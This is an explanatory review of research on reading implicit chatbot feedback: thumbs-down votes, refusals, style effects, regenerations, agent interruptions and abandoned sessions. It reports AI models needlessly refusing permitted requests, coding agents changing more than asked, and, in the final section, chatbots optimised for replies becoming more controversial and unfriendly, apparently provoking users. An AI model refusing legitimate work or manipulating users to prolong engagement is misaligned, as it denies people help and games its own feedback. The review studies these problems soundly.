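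The planted errors are a better test because the researchers knew what was wrong. The judge chose the repaired answer in 81% of 574 such cases for the small model, but in only 55% of 205 for the large one.

The judge could recognise these errors in an easier test. When shown a good answer beside a copy with a planted error, it chose the good one at least 96% of the time. The error was almost the only difference between those answers, whereas two separately revised answers differ in many ways. Revisions made without the complaint made more changes to style and fewer to substance, so the judge was probably favouring polished writing.

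Models were also worse at judging errors that they couldn't fix without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of answers by the small model, where only one answer had fixed the planted error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it had been able to fix that error unaided, and 72% when it had needed the complaint. A developer who uses an LLM judge to decide which complaints are valid may therefore discard some of the most useful ones, where the user caught an error that the judge can't detect.

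The size of this blind spot varies. In a smaller test with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the judge chose the repaired answer 95% of the time.

### Where the two teams disagree

Both teams accept that raw complaints vary in quality. Liu and colleagues call them noisy, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues threw out about half before testing the rest. They disagree about why answers written using a complaint do so badly when judges compare them with other answers. Liu and colleagues think complaints often fail to produce a better answer, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the answers are better but the judges don't notice.

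The planted errors show that judges can miss a real correction. This weakens the case against complaints, because Liu and colleagues used a reward model and GPT-4 to score answers. But missed corrections don't explain why the same kind of training helped on short questions and hurt on long ones, since GPT-4 scored both. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't repeat the training. They revised individual answers using filtered complaints, while Liu and colleagues used unfiltered ones.

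Both teams could be right if raw complaints are too noisy to train on but filtered ones are useful for repairing answers. A fair test would be to train one model on filtered complaints and another on unfiltered ones, then score both on questions with known answers.

Neither team had experts judge whether the original answers had failed. In a small trial, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people compare the revised answers, but found this very difficult because the answers were long and covered so many subjects.

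### Checking thumbs-down answers directly

No public study appears to have had subject experts check a sample of a general-purpose chatbot's answers that users had rated thumbs-down. In the nearest equivalent, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, checked answers from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022.

According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's first report on the chatbot, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes. But three workers judged each answer, and a single dislike counted as agreement. If each worker independently had a 40% chance of disliking an answer, at least one would dislike it 78% of the time, but a majority would dislike it only 35% of the time.

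*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) used majority votes instead. Workers judged nearly 16,000 of the chatbot's answers, including ones users had liked, disliked or not rated, so the set is close to an audit sample.

| User's reaction | Answers | Share judged bad |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 17.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 10.3% |
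| Thumbs-down, off topic | 21,584 | 61.6% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 26,747 | 46.8% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 54.2% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 5,195 | 29.5% |

About 51% of disliked answers were bad (the precision), with the four thumbs-down groups weighted by size. A disliked answer was nearly three times as likely to be bad as an unrated one. But only about 6% of all bad answers got a thumbs-down (the recall), because about 460,000 bad answers went unrated.

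In the later data, leaving out conversations with many offensive messages hardly changes the thumbs-down figures. This gives little support to the suggestion in Meta's first report that hostile users might explain why crowdworkers and users disagreed.

The 51% may not apply to current chatbots, which are far more capable than BlenderBot 3. The workers' judgments were also fairly shallow. They called answers bad for being inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical or repetitive, or for ignoring the previous message. Factual error wasn't among the reported reasons, so the workers may have accepted false statements that a user had caught.

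In specialist products, the users may be experts. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from ten physicians on 208 AI summaries of patients' notes, and 75 of the ratings were negative. The physicians' written comments contained 150 criticisms, including 46 about missing information, 5 about false information, and 34 about format, length, repetition or speed. Some summaries with a positive rating also drew written criticism. Nobody independently checked the negative ratings. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4.

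The most detailed breakdown of negative votes comes from a tool that comments on research papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, had an LLM judge sort all 283 comments that users had voted down. The judge classified 38.5% as wrong, 17.3% as trivial, 15.2% as demanding unreasonable detail, and 6.4% as being about garbled text from file conversion. It classified another 22.3% as correct points that the user had dismissed, and one comment as unclear.

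The share of downvoted comments that were failures is 45% if only wrong comments and those about garbled text count, and 77% if trivial and unreasonable ones count too. The researchers checked only a sample of the judge's labels by hand, and they had no expert verdicts on the papers themselves. They also didn't classify the comments that users hadn't voted on, so it isn't clear how much worse the downvoted ones were than the rest.

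## Complaints about refusals, style and unwelcome answers

Users can give a thumbs-down to an answer that has no errors. The chatbot may have declined the request, written in a style the user dislikes, or said something true but unwelcome. Some of these answers are still failures, so developers can't just dismiss these complaints.

A *refusal* is an answer in which the model declines all or part of a request. Declining to write a fake bank email meant to trick a neighbour out of a password is correct, but declining to explain how to recognise such an email is needless, and is a failure because the answer doesn't fit the request. Models may also needlessly refuse requests for political speech. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, measured how often models refused to write critical flyers and poems in different jurisdictions.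 It warned that products built on these models could spread some governments' restrictions on criticism.

A correct refusal can also be badly worded, for example if it accuses the user of bad intentions. This counts as a failure only if the reviewer's standard covers tone. If the user leaves only a thumbs-down, the reviewer can't tell which of these cases it is.

### Refusals in blind votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests, each with a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier, 88% accurate in a test, to label the rest. The classifier separated ethical refusals from technical ones, such as a model saying that it can't look up today's gold price.

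| Answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

The remaining answers were attempts to help that included a disclaimer. Ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons with ordinary answers.

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they sound moralising. That may be right, but technical refusals may also have been the better answer more often. For example, a refusal to give an unknown gold price should be rated above an invented figure.

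Pasch ran the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds through OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, to see how many of the refusals might have been needless. The tool did not flag 70% of the requests, including some for jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. Some of those refusals may still have been right, because the tool might not flag a request that a model should decline, such as one for a forged reference letter.

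Refusals lost 43% of contests when the tool had flagged the request and 55% when it had not. Losing a vote is therefore only weak evidence that a refusal was needless. Of the ethical refusals that lost, 75% followed an unflagged request, compared with 70% of all ethical refusals.

### How the wording changes the rating

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people neutral questions to ask and a reason for asking each one. For example, a participant might request classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book or to rework into insults. Each participant rated eight prepared answers. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the paper's published coefficients.

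| Answer | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| General information without specifics | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Refusal with an offer of something safer | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Bare refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Giving a reason helped a little, and giving general information helped a lot. The averages in the table also show that participants minded a bare refusal more when their motive was harmless. The researchers conclude that refusals bothered people with harmful motives more, based on a regression, a statistical model that splits the ratings into separate effects. One of those effects was whether the response suited the motive, but the motive and the response already determine that, so the split has no unique solution. The averages don't depend on how the model splits the ratings.

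The motive appeared only in the participants' instructions, so a reviewer reading the conversation would see an innocent question about jokes and call the refusal needless whatever the motive was. The participants were also role-playing, and someone who really wanted to insult people might react differently.

The general-information answers succeeded, but they were deliberately vague and included no notice that anything had been left out. Participants still rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. If the request was legitimate, such an answer is still a failure, but the user is less likely to notice it. Developers who replace open refusals with vague answers could therefore receive fewer complaints because users miss failures they would otherwise have reported.

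Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested refusals unrelated to ethics. They showed each of 599 people 18 questions, paired with true answers, false answers or refusals. A refusal without a reason averaged 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the average to 1.9 for people who saw two refusals. For people who saw four, it rose only to 1.4, which could be due to chance. False answers averaged about 3, even though participants rated them less accurate than true ones.

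By this measure, a chatbot does better by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. But every question had a known answer, so these refusals were needless. People might judge a chatbot less harshly for declining a question nobody could answer.

Correct refusals may often be badly worded. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which declined nearly four-fifths of the time. Most models justified their refusals by calling the request wrong, instead of citing their rules or a lack of ability. The study didn't measure how users reacted. In the Chatbot Arena data, the win rate for ethical refusals was about 9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of added length. Longer refusals have more room for reasons and alternatives, though Pasch didn't test which of these appealed to voters.

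### Why refusals are rare among complaints

Few complaints involve refusals, despite how much users seem to dislike them. Liu and colleagues found refusals in under 3% of the answers that drew written complaints. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in chatbot answers, detected complaints about refusal or evasion from only 3% of participants.

Refusals can be more likely than other answers to draw complaints and still make up a small share of all complaints, if refusals are rare. Suppose that 1% of answers are refusals, and that users flag 3% of refusals and 1% of other answers. Among 10,000 answers, the 100 refusals would draw 3 flags and the 9,900 others would draw 99, so refusals would make up 2.9% of flags. Even if users flagged 10% of refusals, the share would be only about 9%.

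In Chatbot Arena votes, ethical refusals also lost far more often than ordinary answers but made up only about 4% of all losing answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that refusals barely distinguish the answers people chose from those they rejected. This may also be because refusals are rare.

The arithmetic doesn't explain everything. Liu and colleagues didn't find refusals much more often among answers that drew written complaints than in their random sample, as they should have if refusals were three times as likely to draw such complaints. One possible explanation is that Chatbot Arena voters can compare a refusal with another model's answer, while most chatbot users see only the refusal. Another is that some users leave without writing anything.

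Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether refusals make people leave. Chatbot responses are partly random, so a model may refuse one user and answer another who sent almost the same request. Kireyev compared what such users did next in two public collections of conversations. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Departures could therefore hide some complaints, but probably not a threefold difference.

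A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect of refusals. With one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but adjusting for what they had asked reduced the gap to 3 points, which could have been chance. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever reply they get. A developer who compares flags on refusals with flags on all other answers has the same problem, because the requests and the people sending them differ too.

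### How style moves ratings

The cleanest evidence on presentation comes from compar:IA, the French government's version of Chatbot Arena. Since March 2026, when someone enters a request that a model has already answered, the site has chosen at random between generating a new answer, which appears as the model writes it, and showing a stored answer almost at once.

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 texts that had each appeared to voters both gradually and all at once. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called them superficial and incorrect more often when they appeared all at once.

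The reasons users give on a feedback form are therefore less reliable than they look. A user who ticks "inaccurate" may be reacting to how the answer was delivered. The effect might be smaller in an ordinary chatbot, where no second answer is being generated alongside the first, but the experiment shows that people can sincerely misreport why they dislike something.

The evidence on formatting and tone is mostly weaker, because answers that differ in style usually also differ in content. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) adjusted the site's ranking for length and formatting, and the order of the models changed. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) later also adjusted for emoji and emotional tone. Arena, as the site is now called, warns that a positive tone may go with better answers, so the adjustment can't show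 that tone itself wins votes.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) covers about 137,000 votes on compar:IA. It estimates how an answer's odds of winning change when it has more of one feature than the competing answer, with the other measured features held equal.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds of winning | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
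| Bold text | +11% | 53% |
| Length | +8% | 52% |
| Varied vocabulary | +17% | 54% |

Each effect is small, but adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. The adjusted ranking was not clearly better at predicting how models did on outside tests of ability. This is unsurprising, because a longer answer may also be more complete, and adjusting for length removes some of the credit it deserves.

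Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), planted flaws in answers and found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared medical answers and found that the preferred ones tended to be longer and to score lower on safety-related measures. A developer who responds to complaints about style by polishing the writing may therefore raise ratings without fixing the errors.

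Users also differ in how much detail they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found praise for detail from 32% of participants and praise for brevity from 12%. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less in their ratings, so a thumbs-down on a long answer may partly reflect the reader's general preference for shorter ones.

A complaint about style points to a failure if the answer ignored an instruction, such as a two-minute limit for a speech. It may also do so if the presentation makes the answer hard to use, as when a recipe lists the oven temperature after the baking time.

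### Accurate answers that users reject

A user who believes something false may reject the correct answer. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues gives some idea of how well people recognize correct answers in such cases, because its questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built largely around common misconceptions. On average, participants rated true answers only 0.8 points more accurate than false ones on the five-point scale.

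The gap also varied with participants' desire for certainty, which they had reported by rating how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" described them. It was 0.9 points for people with a fairly weak desire and 0.7 for those with a fairly strong one. The researchers didn't ask what participants had believed beforehand, so their ratings of the answers don't show how often people marked one down for contradicting their beliefs.

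A reviewer can settle a factual dispute by looking up the facts. Contested questions, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, are harder because informed people disagree. The reviewer can still check whether the chatbot got the facts right and did what the user asked. If a user asks for the arguments on both sides and gets only one side, the response failed, whichever side the user is on.

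A fair answer will still annoy some people, so the flag rate depends on who is asking. Suppose a chatbot gives a balanced answer about a ban, and 1% of the ban's supporters and 4% of its opponents flag it. With equal numbers of each, the flag rate is 2.5%. If opponents grow to 80% of the audience, it rises to 3.4% even though the answer hasn't changed. A developer who saw only the overall rate could easily conclude that the chatbot had become worse. Training the chatbot to reduce these flags would push it towards the opponents' view.

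The effect of a refusal also varies between groups of users. In Kireyev's data, a refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a set of conversations selected for risky requests. Both groups used the same version of the model on the same site, but they asked for different things.

An answer is more likely to be faulty if supporters and opponents of the ban both flag it unusually often. But developers often don't know which side a user is on, and asking would mean collecting political opinions from people who only wanted information.

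### Four thumbs-down votes

Suppose a reviewer receives four conversations that each ended in a thumbs-down. Under the standard, answers must be accurate and follow the user's instructions, and the chatbot must not forge documents. The standard does not cover tone.

| Request and answer | User's comment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A user lists expenses of £40, £35 and £50 and asks for the total. The chatbot says £115. | None | Failure |
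| A user who skipped work asks for a fake doctor's note. The chatbot declines and explains why lying is wrong. | "I didn't ask for a sermon." | False alarm, from annoyance at a refusal |
| A user asks how to descale a kettle. The chatbot gives correct instructions in 500 words under six headings. | "Just the steps, please." | False alarm, from a preference about style |
| A user connects an employment contract stored online and asks whether it allows freelance work. The chatbot says no. | "That's not true." | Undecided |

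The expenses case is the easiest to judge. The user left no comment, but the conversation contains everything the reviewer needs to work out that the total should be £125. Even if the user pressed the button for another reason, the answer was wrong.

The user's comment about the sermon shows that they disliked the wording, and perhaps the refusal too. Whether the refusal was correct depends on the request. If the user had asked how to get a genuine note from a doctor, the same refusal would have been unnecessary. If the standard prohibited lecturing, the answer would have failed because of its wording, but the fix would be to rewrite the refusal, not to provide the note.

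In the kettle example, the reviewer should check whether the user had already asked for short answers in earlier messages. If so, the chatbot ignored an instruction and the answer failed. Otherwise, the user has stated a new preference, which the next answer should follow.

The contract case could be an error as easily as a disagreement. The user may have read a clause that the chatbot missed, or may not want to accept what the contract says. The log doesn't include the contract, so neither a more careful reviewer nor an LLM judge could tell which.

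The reviewer should record this case as undecided instead of guessing. One of the four flags is then a confirmed failure and one is unknown, so precision is 25% if the chatbot read the contract correctly and 50% if it didn't. Leaving the case out would give 33%, but that assumes undecidable flags point to failures as often as the others do.

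## Regenerated answers, interruptions and abandoned conversations

Users regenerate answers, interrupt agents and leave conversations mainly to get on with what they were doing rather than to give feedback. These actions produce more data than votes do, because every conversation ends somehow. But each has several ordinary causes, so a developer who wants to treat one as a sign of failure has to look at what happened before and after it.

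### Why users regenerate an answer

A user may click regenerate because they found an error, because they want a second birthday poem to choose from, or because a technical fault froze the first answer halfway.

The request can help explain why a user regenerated an answer. If a user regenerates a unit conversion, the first answer probably looked wrong, because there is only one right answer. A regenerated poem is harder to interpret. If the first answer stopped mid-sentence or took two minutes to arrive, that suggests a fault.

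The user's next step further narrows the possible reasons for regenerating an answer. If they go back to the first answer and continue from it, that answer was probably good enough. If they edit the request, they may have noticed that it was unclear. If they leave, either the second answer satisfied them or neither did.

Users who regenerate an answer and continue from the second one may not prefer it, because it is already on the screen and going back to the first takes effort. Even if users always chose the answer they thought was better, they would choose the second about half the time if both were random draws from the same model. They would have to prefer the second well over half the time before a developer could conclude that the first answers were worse than average.

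Typed requests for another attempt, like the repeated requests for summer-camp themes, are just as ambiguous. Even when something did go wrong, a retry doesn't show which part of the system was at fault. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) describes an assistant in the design tool Adobe Express that can search a library of templates and adapt what it finds. A user may retry because the assistant found a suitable template but adapted it badly. When the search fails, the user may not retry, because the model produced something passable without a template.

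Users also reworded requests more often in the chat assistant than in the ordinary template search (44.4% versus 33.1%). Liang and colleagues think most of these users were refining a design, with messages such as "make it bluer". They infer this from how rarely chat requests trigger a search, not from a count of such messages.

### Retries on a companion app

The largest public experiment with retries covered here dates back to 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues worked on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They defined the retry rate as the share of the chatbot's answers that users regenerated at least once. They assumed that a regenerated answer had disappointed the user and that every other answer was reasonable.

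The researchers trained small scoring models on records of how users reacted to past answers. For each new message, the chatbot wrote several candidate answers and sent the one with the highest score. One model predicted whether the user would send another message, another whether the user would accept the answer without a retry, and a third whether both would happen. A separate group of new users used each version for 30 days. The table shows how each version's results differed from those of the same chatbot without a scoring model.

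| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Choosing answers that users were unlikely to retry improved the return rate twice as much as choosing answers that kept them talking, though each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Retries therefore gave some information about what drives people away. But the model trained to avoid retries reduced them no more than the model trained to keep people talking, so it isn't clear what the retry model had learned.

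The retry label also wrongly counts an answer as good if it makes the user leave without pressing the button. The combined label corrects this error, which may be why it did best, though its lead over the retry label is within the margin of error.

None of this shows how many of the retried answers had failed. People on a role-play app may retry to see the story go differently, and Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement.

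### Interrupting an agent

An *agent* is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as editing files or running commands. It may work for minutes at a time, so the user can stop it partway through. They may do this because the agent is making a mistake, or because they have remembered a requirement or decided to do the next step themselves.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene while a coding agent is working, and let them choose several reasons. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked for (51%). About a third intervened because the agent was about to modify files it shouldn't touch or run a risky command.

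Users who interrupt for the last two reasons do so as a precaution, before any damage is done, and sometimes the command would have been harmless. The percentages are also shares of developers, not of interruptions, so a problem that every developer has had once would rank above one that half of them have every day.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions, including complete sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users interrupted about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with around 750 sessions behind them also let the agent act without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

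Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Because experienced users also trust the agent more, their interruptions probably don't mean its work is getting worse.

A made-up example shows how this could double the interruption rate. Suppose an agent starts to go wrong in 10 of every 100 steps, whoever is using it.

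| Per 100 steps | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught by declining an action | 5 | 0 |
| Mistakes caught by interrupting | 3 | 7 |
| Interruptions to add a forgotten detail | 2 | 2 |
| **Total interruptions** | **5** | **9** |

If the log records declined actions separately, the interruption rate is 5% for the new user and 9% for the experienced one, although the agent is equally good in both cases and the experienced user catches one fewer mistake. Closer attention can also raise the rate, since a developer who watches the agent will stop it more often than one who steps away.

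The change with experience may also arise because experienced users give the agent harder tasks, or because they were different from the start. According to The Greek Courier's 2026 repost of the study, the approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged nearly five or more a day. Part of the change may therefore be a difference between heavy and casual users.

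In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the resulting code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A session without interruptions may therefore mean that the agent worked well or that the user wasn't checking its actions closely.

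### Objections in successful sessions

Users can object often to an agent that is doing a reasonable job. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

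Yet when a language model rated every session in the collection for success from 0 to 100, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. A developer who counted each objection as a failed session would badly underestimate these agents. In the study's classification, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects details until the result is right.

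The success ratings don't show whether a particular interruption was justified. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, one of the most common patterns was a user interrupting and ending the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. Some of those agents may have been taking the right approach.

Another check is whether users kept the work. Developers saved about 59% of the code that agents wrote, but people also keep bad work. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code, users kept 65% of its code, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. The code from the first group introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. Users in those sessions may have kept more because they checked less.

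The user's next message is often more useful than the interruption itself. "You're editing the wrong file" suggests that the agent made a mistake, while "also add a dark mode" suggests that the user had a new idea. If the user restarts the same task without comment, the reviewer has to look at what the agent was doing when it was stopped.

### Leaving because the answer was good

Researchers call it *good abandonment* when a results page meets the searcher's need without a click or a further search. For example, someone who searches the web for tomorrow's weather can read the forecast on the results page and leave. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) cites earlier work on search logs that found good abandonment to be common, especially on phones. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) points out that people also leave because the results were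 bad, something interrupted them, or they weren't looking for anything in particular.

A chatbot gives the whole answer in the conversation, so users often have nothing to click. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) warns that they may leave as soon as they have what they want, without giving any positive feedback.

The best recent measurement comes from Microsoft, whose search pages now include AI-written answers. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked trained judges to watch recordings of search sessions and decide whether each search had succeeded.

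| | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| User clicked a result | 4,684 | 325 |
| User left without clicking | 1,008 | 887 |

As a flag for unsuccessful searches, leaving without a click had a recall of 73% and a precision of 47%, so just over half of the abandoned searches had succeeded. The recall is far higher than the roughly 6% for thumbs-down votes on BlenderBot 3 because leaving takes no effort, but the comparison is loose. The researchers deliberately included many difficult sessions, so the figures don't describe ordinary searches. The judges also inferred success from what people did, so a wrong answer that satisfied the searcher could count as a success.

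Behaviour on the page helps to show whether users found what they needed before leaving. Hwang and colleagues found that success was more likely if the user spent some time on the page, didn't scroll down immediately or scan far through the results, and didn't follow up with a reworded search that suggested they were struggling. No single sign was enough, since a long time on the page can mean that the user is reading the answer or that they can't find it.

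The team's model combined these signs and reached a balanced accuracy of 68% on abandoned searches. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on successful and unsuccessful searches, so guessing would score 50%. The company's previous rule scored 45%. Even with detailed records of scrolling and timing, the new model misjudged about a third of exits.

The distinction can change product decisions. In one Microsoft experiment, a new way of ranking results increased clicks but reduced the estimated number of good exits. Judged by clicks alone, the new ranking would have looked like a clear improvement. A measure that also counted good exits showed no significant change overall, and the team investigated further.

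### Exits with other causes

Some users leave because the answer was slow. To measure this effect, Chen and colleagues used busy periods at the companies that run the models, which delayed answers regardless of their content. On compar:IA, each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was nearly two minutes, users were 3.6 points less likely to ask a follow-up than in the fastest tenth.

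Slower answers didn't detectably lose more votes, so worse text doesn't explain why these visitors left. In WildChat's records of ordinary ChatGPT use, busy periods also made people less likely to continue. On Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Some sessions are recorded as abandoned even though the user did not give up. Liang and colleagues report that 59.5% of chat sessions in Adobe Express ended in abandonment, meaning that the user took no meaningful action such as exporting a design. But when someone leaves the chat to export their design, the system logs the export under a new session, so the chat session counts as abandoned. The rate also depends on which actions count as meaningful. Under different definitions, between 7.6% and 40.5% of sessions included one, so the abandonment rate could have been as high as 92.4%.

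Technical limits end conversations too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 39% of developers often reached a usage limit before finishing a task, and 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. The old session then looks abandoned, although the user is still working on the same problem in a new one.

It is risky to treat a silent exit as a sign of failure. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The model labelled 63% of them as failures, and in 79% of those the user had given no overt sign of a problem. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation.

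Potts and Sudhof suggest that walkaways are so common because failures often make people leave. But nearly two-thirds of all conversations contained only one user message, so leaving without comment was normal. To show that failures caused the exits, the researchers would have to compare how often users left after failures with how often they left after good answers. Claude also made its final judgments from a short list of signals extracted from each conversation, not from the conversation itself.

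### Leaving because the answer was bad

Tie, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Give Up Now?*, give the strongest evidence that bad answers drive people away. They asked 26 people, mostly students, to copy a web page with ChatGPT's help. The task had 13 parts, such as inserting a profile picture and building a form, and the researchers scored each part out of three. Participants had unlimited time and thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. When asked in an interview afterwards whether they had ever wanted to give up on ChatGPT, 17 said yes.

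The odds of wanting to give up were 11 times as high with unhelpful answers as with helpful ones, and three times as high with partly helpful answers. The odds were about a sixth lower with each additional prompt, perhaps because people who still have hope are more likely to keep trying.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 11 doesn't multiply the chance by 11. If 40% of people wanted to give up after helpful answers, the odds would be 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 11 gives 7.3, which is a chance of 88%, a little over twice the original 40%.

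The exact figure deserves little weight. The published standard error implies a range from about 4 to 32. The researchers recorded the wish to give up once per participant, not once per answer, so the data can't show that people wanted to leave straight after a bad answer. The paper also describes adjusting for each individual participant, which shouldn't be possible when the outcome is always the same for a given participant.

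A deeper problem is that the researchers counted an answer as helpful if the participant kept its code and unhelpful if the participant deleted all of it or started again. A fed-up participant could have deleted usable code, and the answer would then have been counted as unhelpful. The scores for the finished parts of the page were a more independent measure, and they had no clear relationship with wanting to give up.

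The study is still much easier to interpret than a log, because the researchers knew what participants were trying to build and saw what they did after they stopped asking. One professional developer told the researchers, "This is not a good fix," paused for over two minutes, and edited the code by hand. Another participant struggled to describe part of the page to ChatGPT and spent about 19 minutes building it alone. In a later round with GPT-5.1, a developer switched to an online tutorial because it was more fun, saying, "It feels like I'm actually coding."

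Only the first of these three clearly left because of a bad answer. In a chat log, all three would look like someone who had finished the page, because each conversation would end with an answer and no reply. The lab setting also removed many of the ordinary reasons people leave, such as reaching their bus stop.

Good abandonment can be common even if the elevenfold figure is correct. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers fail, and that 60% of users leave after a sound answer. If the odds of leaving are eleven times as high after a failed answer, 94% of users leave after one. The developer then sees 540 exits after sound answers and 94 after failures, so only 15% of exits follow a failure, compared with a failure rate of 10% across all answers.

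Leaving can even be slight evidence that the answer was good. If annoyed users tend to stay and argue, so that only 40% leave after a failure, then 7% of exits follow a failure. Whether annoyed users stay probably depends on the product, since a user with a broken spreadsheet has more reason to stay than one who was asking out of curiosity.

### What happens when chatbots aim for longer conversations

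A long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it, has a big task, or can't get a usable answer. On Chai, where people chatted for enjoyment, the scoring model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with a negative tone at Google ran longer than the others.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested what happens when a chatbot chooses its messages to get replies. They trained models on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot's public conversations to predict how a user would respond. For each message, the chatbot generated 20 candidates and sent the one with the best prediction. The researchers also tried to predict how long the rest of the conversation would be but couldn't train an effective model, so they used whether the user replied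 and the length of the next reply as substitutes.

Crowdworkers compared the new messages with those of the original chatbot, and GPT-3.5 labelled messages that were controversial or unfriendly.

| What the chosen message should produce | Controversial | Unfriendly | Wins minus losses against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (original chatbot) | 17% | 9% | n/a |
| Any reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
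| A reply of at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | +12 points |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6% | +9.5 points |

Optimizing the chatbot to get any reply from users made more of its messages controversial and unfriendly, and crowdworkers did not like it any better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked users into answering once more. Optimizing for long replies did not change the share of controversial messages, but it also made the chatbot less friendly, and a long reply can be an angry one.

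The percentages all fall on whole or half points, which suggests that the researchers checked about 200 messages per version. If so, controversial messages rose by 15, which is borderline, and unfriendly ones rose by only seven, which could easily be chance. The fall in controversial messages when the chatbot aimed for joyful replies is more convincing.

The same incentive applies to current chatbots. A developer who treats every exit as a failure and trains a model to prevent exits rewards whatever keeps people typing. That could include leaving out the last step of an answer or starting an argument.

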